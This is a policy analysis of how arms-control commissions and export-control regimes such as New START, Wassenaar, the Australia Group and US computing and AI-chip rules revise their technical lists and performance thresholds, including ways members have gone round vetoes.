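Under Article XV, an amendment to the treaty had to be ratified in the same way as the treaty itself. But the commission could change the Protocol (the long document of detailed rules attached to the treaty) and its annexes, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations, so it could not have lowered the limit of 1,550 warheads in this way.

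Inspectors under New START used radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and the treaty's Protocol listed the instruments they could bring. In one of its changes, on 11 April 2017, the treaty's commission replaced two entries in the American list with new descriptions of neutron detectors and electronic counters. It also let each side seal the equipment cases and required inspectors to remove any device found to measure other kinds of radiation. The agreement took effect the day the two commissioners signed it. The treaty itself took almost ten months to take effect after it was signed, and the US Senate held more than 20 hearings on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016).

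The Bilateral Consultative Commission made eight agreements, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). It used its power under Article XV for three of them, from 2015 and 2017. Besides changing the detector list, it moved the date of an annual discussion about missile test data and adjusted the reporting periods for 2018 so that the two sides exchanged figures for 5 February, the day the limits began to apply.

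The restriction to minor matters was sensible because legislatures may insist on approving important agreements, even if a commission can reach them quickly. In 1997, American and Russian negotiators used the commission of an older treaty to reach agreements on missile defence. Russia's parliament then refused to let START II, another arms treaty, take effect until the United States ratified those agreements, according to the US *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. The United States never did, and START II never took effect.

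### Why the commission acted and the board did not

A legal power to update a list has little effect if nobody uses it. The Additional Protocol is the clearest evidence, because the board had an easy procedure for making changes and still made none in a quarter of a century. The NPT is weaker evidence, since its parties may have left Article VIII unused only because they expected any proposal to fail.

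New START's commission made only small changes, but it seems to have used its power to make them because the same officials dealt with each other regularly, inspections produced practical problems, and both governments gained from solving them. Under Article 16(b) of the Additional Protocol, by contrast, there is no expert group until the board decides to create one, and no government suffers much from waiting another year. The NPT's review conferences also meet regularly but have a poor record, so regular meetings are not enough on their own.

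### When one of the two parties leaves

Russia closed its nuclear sites to American inspectors in August 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, although it promised to keep to the main limits, according to TASS's *End of Russia-US nuclear accords*. Russia had already postponed a session of the treaty's commission due to open in Cairo in November 2022, and the two sides appear not to have held one since.

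New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had extended it by five years in 2021, and the treaty allowed no further extension. The commission's agreements ended with it, as their terms required. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that President Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said Russia was violating it. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China and that no talks were under way. In the meantime, the drafters at the NPT conference had deleted a direct call for the two countries to negotiate a successor.

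The second lesson, which New START strongly supports, is that a two-party commission is quick only while both parties cooperate. The commission could change a rule in a day because only two governments had to agree, but for the same reason either could shut it down by staying away. That weakness would also matter for a draft AI agreement that the United States and China would run. Even with cooperation, changes did not always come steadily. The last of the eight agreements dates from October 2017, perhaps because little needed fixing after that, and Russia did not close its sites until almost five years later.

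A larger membership helps only if the other members can act despite one party's objection. The NPT's review conferences have far more members, but the dispute between Iran and the United States still helped prevent agreement on the 2026 text. A majority of the IAEA's board could update the protocol's lists over one government's objection, though it has never tried.

The loss of the commission did less damage to New START's central limits than it might have done to a technical list. A cap of 1,550 warheads meant the same in 2026 as in 2011, so Russia could promise to observe it without further meetings. The detector list would eventually have needed another revision, but after 2022 the commission was no longer meeting to make one.

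## How do export-control groups update their lists when one member objects?

The 42 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, decide by consensus which weapons and sensitive technologies should need an export licence. Other members say that Russia has used the consensus rule to keep new technologies off the common list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Most of them have responded by controlling such technologies under their own laws, which the arrangement allows.

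### The yearly cycle

Wassenaar replaced COCOM, a Cold War group of 17 governments that restricted exports to communist countries until 1994, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, says in the speech *General Debate Statement* that the group started in 1996 with 33 members. Russia, the main target of COCOM's controls, was one of the 33 and so gained a say over Wassenaar's controls.

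Changes to the list go through the same steps each year:

1. A member government proposes adding, rewording or removing an entry.
2. The Experts Group, made up of specialists from the member governments, works on the wording and on any numbers in it.
3. The Plenary, where every member has a seat, decides by consensus, usually in December.
4. Each government writes the agreed change into its own export regulations.

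The arrangement published new lists on 5 December 2025, the day after that year's plenary ended, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025). Changes to national law take longer. The European Union's version of the new lists took effect on 20 November 2026, so a German exporter would not have needed a licence for an item proposed in January 2025 until about 22 months later. When the pandemic forced members to cancel their meetings in 2020, the old lists stayed in force.

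NTI notes that Wassenaar has no formal way to enforce compliance because it is not a treaty. Members agree to require licences for listed goods, but each government decides whether to grant them. One member might therefore sell a listed laser to a buyer that another member had turned down.

### What passed and what failed

The members have agreed on some changes at every plenary since the invasion. The table draws on NTI for 2022 to 2024 and on the chair's statement for 2025.

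| Plenary | Reported changes |
|---|---|
| 30 November–1 December 2022 | New controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion |
| 30 November 2023 | New controls on high-performance electronic equipment; clearer entries on optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption |
| 4–5 December 2024 | Updated controls on intrusion software and on systems that monitor internet traffic |
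| 3–4 December 2025 | Updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites; removal of entries on some temperature sensors and on underwater vision and lighting systems |

The next plenary is due in December 2026.

The official statements mention no failed proposals, so someone who read only these documents would not know that the members had disagreed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated and improved the lists in light of "international security developments, technological change and market trends". The 2023 and 2024 statements contain the same sentence.

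Three sources attribute stalled changes to the control lists to Russia. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, spoke of controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*. In September 2025 the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) cited "the behaviour of Russia" as the reason for the small number of changes that Wassenaar and similar groups had made in 2024. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook summary by the Stockholm peace research institute, also attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto.

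These accounts agree, and there is little reason to doubt that Russia objected. But the Commission represents one side of the dispute, and the meetings are closed, so outsiders can't check which proposals Russia opposed, what reasons it gave, or whether other members shared its view. Under the Rotterdam Convention, several opponents of listing chrysotile seem to have stayed silent in 2011 while Canada objected. A Wassenaar member with its own doubts about a new control could likewise stay silent while another member objects.

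No public document lists the blocked proposals. The best substitute is a group of entries that the EU added to its own list in 2025, because the Commission described them as commitments its members had made that were not yet on the Wassenaar list. Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* includes these among them:

- quantum computers, with the cooling systems, amplifiers and testing tools that go with them
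- certain high-performance chips
- equipment for making chips, including parts for lithography with extreme ultraviolet light, which prints very fine circuit patterns
- machines that print metal parts, and some of the metal powders they use
- technology for coatings that resist corrosion at high temperatures

The entries show what the members failed to agree on, but they don't prove that Russia vetoed every item. NTI separately records that members did not reach consensus on quantum computing in 2024.

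The law firm Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) goes too far in claiming that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" since 2022. If NTI's record is right, the members adopted new controls in 2022 and 2023. Russia seems to have blocked only some additions, or perhaps became stricter over time.

Relaxing controls has been easier than adding them. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the latest round of agreed changes raised the general power limit for one common type of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts and the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. A government that opposes new controls has no reason to object to loosening old ones. During this kind of deadlock, the group can therefore remove goods that have become ordinary but may fail to add newly dangerous ones.

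Russia also has an interest in blocking additions to Wassenaar's lists. The EU normally copies these additions onto its own list of dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses), and EU sanctions ban exports of everything on that list to Russia. Some objectors in the Rotterdam Convention had a similar complaint about certification schemes that rely on the convention's list.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of what AI agreements could learn from older ones, discusses the Russian objections under the heading of non-compliance. This is the wrong category because consensus gives every member the right to refuse. Russia may have acted in bad faith without breaking any rule, so better enforcement would not have helped. Expelling Russia would presumably require consensus too, so Russia could block it.

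### National lists

The simplest response was for each government to act alone. Spain and the Netherlands adopted national controls in 2023, and the United Kingdom followed in 2024. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* also names France, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that the national lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. New Zealand introduced its own controls on some electronics, computers and manufacturing equipment on 30 October 2025.

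A national list avoids the veto, and a government can change it whenever it likes. But inside the EU it has a serious weakness, because goods move freely between member states. If Spain controls a cooling system for quantum computers and Portugal does not, a company could ship the system from Madrid to Lisbon without an export licence and then export it from the EU there. Dombrovskis used this kind of loophole to argue for a single EU list.

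EU law offers a partial remedy. Governments must notify the Commission of their national lists, and the Commission publishes them together. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that Article 10(1) of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation then allows one member state to require a licence for goods on another's list. In the example, Portugal could use Spain's list to stop the shipment, but it would have no duty to do so, and its customs officers would have to know what Spain had listed.

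In April 2025 the European Commission recommended that governments share their draft lists with one another and invite comments before adopting them (*EU bolsters economic security*, 2025). Better coordination would reduce accidental differences in wording, but it would not help where one government didn't want a control.

### The American licence exception

The United States gave other governments a reason to match its controls. On 6 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, began requiring a licence to send certain quantum, chipmaking and metal-printing items to any country. Close allies would normally have been exempt from many such requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) then created an exception for destinations whose governments had "implemented equivalent controls" on the same items.

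The exception made these controls plurilateral, the term that Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies* (2024) uses for the new licence requirement. A country that adopted a matching control made it easier for its companies to buy from American suppliers, while companies elsewhere still had to wait for licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides item by item which countries qualify for License Exception IEC. The first table of countries, in *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), allowed exports of metal-printing equipment to Italy and the United Kingdom but not to France. France qualified for some of the electronics, and Australia for only part of one electronics entry.

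The table could also change faster than any Wassenaar procedure would have allowed. The bureau posted a new version on 17 September, twelve days after the first, adding Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items. A rule of 16 October updated the regulations to refer to the new version, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024).

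The United States alone decides whether another country's control is equivalent to its own. It can add a country in days and could presumably remove one as fast. The incentive to adopt equivalent controls depends on American companies making things that others want to buy, so a smaller country could copy the legal design exactly and get no response.

### How the EU added the blocked items

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation has one list, Annex I, for all 27 member states. The Commission updates it by delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. The Council, where the member governments sit, and the European Parliament each have two months to object, and either can extend that period by another two months.

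Until 2025 the Commission used this power to copy what Wassenaar and similar groups had already decided. The 2024 update, for example, followed decisions from 2023 (European Commission, *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*, 2024). A Russian veto at Wassenaar therefore kept an item off the EU's common list as well.

Article 17(1) lets the Commission amend the list in line with commitments that member states have "accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes", but it does not expressly require the regime itself to have adopted a change. On that basis, the Commission suggested in a January 2024 white paper that it could add a blocked item by delegated act if the member states committed themselves to controlling it.

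EU ministers discussed the idea in May 2024 and asked for more analysis of an act for "temporarily introducing new items". On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments. The Commission consulted national experts in June and adopted the new list on 8 September. Parliament had until 8 November to object, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The list took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the commitments.

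The blocked items are numbered in a separate 500 series so that exporters can tell them from entries the regimes have agreed on. The ministers had spoken of temporary additions, but the articles of the 2025 regulation give no expiry date. The Commission can still remove or narrow an entry in a later update.

### Did Article 17 allow it?

The Commission has a reasonable textual argument, because Article 17 refers to commitments that governments have accepted, and all 27 governments said they had accepted these ones. Wassenaar members had proposed and discussed the items in the group, so the commitments had a real connection with it. Either the Council or Parliament could have stopped the regulation, but neither did.

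On a stricter reading, a government accepts a commitment "as a member" of a group only when the group makes a decision. A promise among the EU's own governments would then be EU policy, whatever they called it. This reading also fits the usual reason for giving the Commission such a power, which is to carry out decisions made elsewhere. If any joint promise counted, member states could add almost any technology this way, and Parliament could only object afterwards instead of helping to write the law as it normally does.

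Cyprus makes the Commission's reading a little harder to defend. It belongs to the EU but is not among Wassenaar's 42 members, so it can't have accepted any commitments as a Wassenaar member. According to the memorandum, the member states accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", which may be an attempt to cover this gap. The Commission's reading is defensible, but a company that lost a valuable export could plausibly challenge it in court.

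Under this procedure, one reluctant EU government could probably still have vetoed the change. The Commission emphasised that all the member states had accepted the commitments, and Article 17 doesn't mention a majority. The EU replaced a group that included Russia with a smaller one whose members already largely agreed.

It has since used the method again. The member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting entries took effect on 20 November. According to National Law Review, they cover more chipmaking equipment, certain chips for data centres, silicon carbide fibre equipment and technology for gas turbine compressors, among other things. The same update loosened one of the 2025 controls, on the technology for developing and producing quantum computers. So the new entries are already getting the yearly updates that Wassenaar is supposed to provide.

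| Route | Who must agree | Speed in a known case | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar decision, then EU law | All 42 members, with no objection from the Council or Parliament | About eleven and a half months from the 2025 plenary to EU law | Every Wassenaar member, once it changes its own rules |
| National list | One government | No common timetable | That country, plus any EU state that chooses to rely on it |
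| US licence exception | The US bureau, after another government adopts an equivalent control | Twelve days from the first table to the second | Exports under American rules |
| EU commitments outside Wassenaar | Apparently all 27 EU states, with no objection from the Council or Parliament | Just under six months in 2025; about seven in 2026 | The EU, plus countries that copy its list |

### What is lost by going round the veto

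At least 33 of Wassenaar's 42 members now have these controls, although they don't all cover the same items. Twenty-six of them are EU countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand have matching or similar controls on at least some of the items. Norway copies the EU's list into its regulations, as Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains. The other nine members, which include Russia, India, South Korea and Türkiye, have no Wassenaar commitment to control anything the group could not agree on.

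The effect of a control depends on who makes the item. Very few companies can build machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and most of the important suppliers are in countries with controls. A buyer refused by all of them has no other supplier. Many more companies make metal printers, so a refused buyer may find another seller, and the control may mainly move the sale to a different country.

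Companies also have to deal with several lists. An exporter with factories in Germany and the United States may find the same machine in the EU's 500 series and the American 900 series, with slightly different descriptions. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) named the risk of a patchwork as a weakness of the existing EU system. The 2025 update reduced that risk inside the EU but could not change the differences with lists outside it. National authorities still decide on licences under a common list, so two EU states can give different answers to the same application. In a policy brief, Bora and Rueda (2025) report that the larger member states resist a more unified export policy.

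The harder objection is about legitimacy. Molnár describes Wassenaar's lists as a "public good" that any country can use, and the group holds regular discussions with 45 non-members. A government in Asia or Latin America can tell its exporters that it follows an international standard which Russia, India and the United States all accepted, but it would find a list drawn up in Brussels and Washington harder to defend. The white paper itself, in the copy published by the Council of the EU, called the multilateral approach "the first best way" to build export controls.

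This loss is easy to exaggerate, because Wassenaar never had universal approval. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), people in China, which is not a member, see the arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and it has encouraged the country to develop its own defence technology. New chip controls outside Wassenaar are unlikely to make that opinion much worse. The loss is more likely to come from members such as India and South Africa, which might accept a control they helped write but have no particular reason to copy one written without them.

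The governments were probably right to go ahead. Otherwise, quantum and chipmaking equipment would have stayed uncontrolled until Russia dropped its objection, and Dombrovskis's loophole would have remained open. They have also kept the old forum going, which limits the damage. SIPRI found no significant efforts to dismantle the existing instruments during 2025. If relations improve, the members could still move the 500-series items onto the common list.

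### The Australia Group

A group can avoid this problem by not admitting countries that are likely to object. Neither Russia nor China belongs to the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on chemicals, germs and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its members are 42 countries and the EU, almost the same number as Wassenaar's, and it also works by consensus without a treaty.

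The Australia Group has been able to tighten its lists. In changes that reached EU law in November 2026, it lowered the threshold for automated machines that build DNA and RNA from those able to make continuous chains longer than 1,500 bases, the chemical units of genetic code, to those starting at 500. It also added a chemical that can be used to make weapons. Members updated the lists again at their plenary in Paris in June 2026, and the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026) criticised Russia over the poisonings of Alexei Navalny and Sergei Skripal. Russia is not a member, and would be very unlikely to have accepted that text if it were.

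This suggests that consensus can work well in a group of 40 or so governments if they want roughly the same thing. The comparison with Wassenaar is imperfect, however. Almost every country has joined treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, so a new entry on the Australia Group's list helps enforce a ban that governments have already accepted. No treaty bans quantum computers or fast chips. The chip trade also involves much more money, and allies could easily disagree over it even without Russia's involvement.

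Leaving out Russia and China also limits the group's reach, because both have large chemical industries and neither has agreed to its controls. The group tries to make up for this by publishing its lists and encouraging non-members to adopt them, and many do. Fewer formally promise to follow the group's rules. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first countries since Kazakhstan in 2015. As in Wassenaar, members keep full control over their own licences, so even a well-maintained list does not guarantee that they will all refuse the same buyer.

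### Rereading the missile rules

The United States bypassed the Missile Technology Control Regime for the opposite purpose, to loosen a control. The regime dates from 1987, and its 35 members, including Russia, also decide by consensus. Its strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a strong presumption of refusal to any export in that category.

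The drafters were thinking mainly of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. Large military drones such as the American Reaper came much later. They easily exceed both limits, although they fly slowly and return to base. American officials and manufacturers complained that the rule led buyers to choose China, which is outside the regime and had been selling armed drones in the Middle East.

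The United States first proposed that the group make an exception for slower drones, but the members did not reach consensus. In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat certain drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as belonging to the less restricted category. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would assess exports of large drones as it assesses exports of crewed military aircraft. The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre limits remain in the text, but the United States no longer applies the presumption that went with them to these drones.

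One government could change what the rule meant in practice for drones, without amending it or getting any other member's agreement, because the regime is not a treaty and leaves each export decision to the exporting government. The 2021 decision on aerosols under the Chemical Weapons Convention also changed a rule's practical meaning without amending it, but 85 governments voted for that decision.

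The American position has some merit, because a limit written for missiles fit these aircraft badly and the members had failed to update it. But large drones and cruise missiles share some technology, which is why the drafters put both in the same category. The limits also worked partly because nobody had to judge what an aircraft was for. Once the largest exporter applies a different test, other members can do the same with their own products. Russia could classify one of its large drones as an aircraft, and the United States would have no vote on that decision.

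## How have export controls on computers revised their performance thresholds?

Export controls on fast computers have long relied on a single measure of how quickly a machine calculates. They are therefore the closest precedent for a compute threshold, although a compute threshold measures total computation instead of speed.

The United States has tried three ways of keeping its performance thresholds for computer exports current. It has changed the number, usually by raising it, and it has changed the metric, the formula that produces the number. In January 2025 it also tied a threshold to an outside benchmark so that the threshold could move without a new decision, but it abandoned that rule before companies had to comply.

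### Changing the number

From 1991 to 2006, exporters rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the MTOPS formula and its replacement. The MTOPS formula multiplies the most operations a processor can complete in a second by a weight for word length, which is one third plus the number of bits divided by 96. A 64-bit operation counts in full (1/3 + 64/96 = 1), and a 32-bit operation counts as two thirds. If several processors share memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts as three quarters. A computer with four processors, each doing 1,000 million 64-bit operations a second, scores 1,000 + (3 × 750) = 3,250 MTOPS.

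In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licences, while tier 4 countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, describes the system.

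The table lists the tier 3 limits above which a computer needed a licence and the machines officials cited to justify each change. It draws on GAO's reports, the 2006 rule, and *Export Controls*, a GAO official's testimony (Johnson 2000).

| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers | Machines that officials cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS | Computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS, expected to be widely available by 1997 |
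| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | 12,300 MTOPS | Computers with four and eight Pentium processors, expected by July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 20,000 MTOPS | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS | An eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2001 |
| Between late 2000 and January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS | – |
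| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | Servers with 32 Itanium processors, expected in early 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS (new metric) | 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS | Chinese clusters on a public list of the 500 fastest computers |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports a nearly thousandfold increase since 1993, which implies a limit of roughly 200 MTOPS that year.

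The limits kept rising because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected to sell one that scored 6,100 that autumn. Officials looked at the computers that companies would build from such chips and set the limit just above them. They argued that once a computer sells in the tens of thousands, no government can track where each one goes.

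This reasoning takes little account of what an adversary could do with a computer. American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. A 2001 Energy Department report found that 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. By 2002, machines at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. The government had lost confidence that it could keep such machines from anyone, even though they were still as useful for weapons work as before.

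Some of that availability resulted from US policy. GAO found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. But the United States did not generally control processors and other components, as Johnson pointed out, so buyers could get American parts and assemble the computers themselves.

The forecasts were also sometimes wrong. The January 2002 increase relied on an industry prediction that ten companies would soon sell 32-processor Itanium servers. When GAO contacted them that spring, only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability, and its officials said they lacked the resources. There was also little commercial urgency, since exporters had applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more in 2001, and the department had approved all but one.

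The United States made the 2002 change without consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose other members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. American companies could therefore sell machines nearly seven times as powerful as that limit allowed without a licence. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach.

### What notice to Congress did to the pace

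Loosening the limits in 1996 caused a political problem when American computers went to China and Russia without licenses, including 17 sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in November 1997 with the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which added two checks.

The first required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before each sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer who needed no licence. If any of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

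As a second check, the President could raise the level at which exporters had to give notice only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of comparable computers abroad, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

Because of the wait, some limits were nearly obsolete when they took effect. The military limit of 6,500 MTOPS, announced in July 1999, took effect in January 2000. On 1 February the President announced that it would almost double after six months, and by the end of August he had announced another increase, to 28,000 MTOPS. This time the licence limit changed immediately, but the notice level did not reach 28,000 until February 2001, around the time officials expected 26,000-MTOPS machines to be widely available.

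To allow for the delay, officials had to forecast the market further ahead, which made them rely more on manufacturers' sales plans. Computer exporters lobbied for a shorter delay, according to the U.S. *Senate Hearing 106-596*, and Congress later cut it to 60 days.

Congress received little analysis in return for the delay that the law imposed on raising the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) compared the President's August 2000 report with a government-sponsored study. The study identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the report mentioned only 22. GAO found similar faults in 2002 and 2006, but the limits still rose each time. The Defense Department replied in 2006 that a complete list of military uses was impractical. That may well be true, but it would mean the law delayed increases for an assessment that the government was not going to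 produce.

### Changing the metric

In December 1997, long before the government replaced MTOPS, a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found that computers' delivered performance could differ from their MTOPS score by a factor of two. The score depended heavily on a processor's clock speed. It did not account for how fast a machine fetched data from memory, so the rules could treat two equally capable computers differently.

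The formula also made ordinary and exceptional machines look more alike, though it was meant to separate them. Cheap processors had gained extra instructions for handling sound and video, and these could as much as double a machine's apparent scientific power. Meanwhile, the formula understated the power of vector supercomputers, which perform the same calculation on long rows of numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

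Clusters were a bigger problem because engineers could link many small computers into one large system. By 2000 such systems had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit in August of that year. A laboratory in China could buy every part without a licence. Clusters were harder to run than a supercomputer from a single manufacturer and, according to a 2001 Defense Department analysis, were not a full substitute for one. The State Department nevertheless thought clusters had made the controls unworkable.

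The US government took more than seven years to act on doubts raised in 1997. GAO recommended a panel of experts in December 2000, and the Commerce Department convened one in 2004. The 1998 act may have contributed to the delay because it expressed its limits in MTOPS, and the department told GAO in 2002 that it needed a change in the law to replace the metric. International agreement came much faster. The United States and Japan proposed a new formula in 2005. Wassenaar's members first considered the new limit at their April meeting that year and agreed to the formula in December. The United States changed its regulations on 24 April 2006, after the usual report to Congress.

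The new measure was Adjusted Peak Performance. It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. It then multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, and gives the result in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through an example using an ordinary AMD processor:

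1. The processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completes two operations per cycle, which makes 0.0052 trillion operations a second.
2. It is not a vector processor, so its rating is 0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT.
3. A server with four of these processors rates 0.00624 WT, far below the limit of 0.75.

If a buyer connects 1,024 of these servers by Ethernet, a standard type of network, the whole cluster is still rated 0.00624 WT, because the rules add processors together only when special hardware connects them. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with the same number of processors, 4,096, has its own high-speed network and is therefore rated 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. The new metric mostly excluded clusters, which was reasonable if the government couldn't control them anyway, but the rating no longer showed how much computing power a buyer could assemble.

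The new metric also loosened the controls. Between 2002 and 2006, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export on detailed conditions. All but one could now go to China, India or Russia without a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006). The agencies could not document why they had chosen 0.75 WT over other limits, although they insisted their process had been rigorous. Outsiders can easily miss such a change because they can't compare 190,000 MTOPS with 0.75 WT without recalculating each machine's rating.

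After 2006 the US government resumed raising the threshold. The 2015 Wassenaar plenary agreed to a higher threshold, and the President reported it to Congress on 1 June 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

### AI chips designed to stay below the limit

Adjusted Peak Performance is a poor measure of AI chips, because training an AI model relies mostly on shorter operations of 16 or even 8 bits, which it ignores. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore introduced a separate test for chips sold to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions together:

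- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI models, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also reached the limit of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the control by reducing whichever feature its customers would miss least.

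The bureau changed the metric a year later, in October 2023. It dropped the data-transfer condition and named the processing score "total processing performance". A score of 4,800 now triggered the control by itself, so the A800 became controlled. The bureau also added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small, efficient ones that each stayed below 4,800.

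The new rule also set lower limits for less powerful chips, covering those with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, just below the score in the first limit and the density in the second. When GAO asked computer industry representatives in 2000 about replacing MTOPS with a standard performance test, they predicted that designers could get round whichever test the government chose.

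The bureau replaced its AI chip metric in a year, while replacing MTOPS took more than eight. The bureau moved faster largely because it acted alone and under its own regulations. But in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, even though the chip was still below the published limits. That summer, the government agreed to let sales resume.

In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its licensing policy for China without changing the 4,800 limit. It would now consider applications case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, with memory bandwidth (the rate at which they move data to and from memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters still needed a licence, but they had a better chance of getting one, even for some chips scoring more than four times the limit.

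### Tying the number to an outside benchmark

The idea of a limit that updates automatically dates back to at least 2000, when experts suggested to GAO that the government could require licences for any computer powerful enough to appear on the Top 500, a list of the world's fastest computers that two universities update twice a year. The limit would rise as the slowest computer on each new list became faster.

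Sandia National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, analysed a version based on sales. Every six months, the Commerce Department would identify which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. Critics doubted the sales figures would be reliable, and a government official objected that such a limit would ignore national security. The objection is fair, but the limits that officials set by hand also followed the market.

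Neither proposal became law. In 2006 officials used the Top 500 as evidence when they chose the limit of 0.75 WT, and GAO criticised them because the list relies on what owners report about their own machines. The criticism would have been stronger if the limit had been tied automatically to the list, because an owner could then have changed the limit by exaggerating or hiding a machine's speed.

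The US government adopted an outside benchmark in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule controlled chips and also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights the developer had published for anyone to download, and unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, which served as the benchmark.

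If a company published a model's weights, any weaker models that the rule controlled would no longer need licences. Officials would not have to propose a new threshold or consult an industry panel. As with computers in the 1990s, the reasoning was that controlling a product serves little purpose when buyers can get an equal or better one elsewhere. This applies even more clearly to a published model, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

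The link had weaknesses too. Someone would have to decide which published model was the most powerful, and developers don't always disclose how much computation they used. A single company, possibly in a country the controls targeted, could loosen the controls for everybody by publishing a strong model. The exemption could only remove models from control, so if researchers found a dangerous ability in models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the government would still have to lower the threshold itself.

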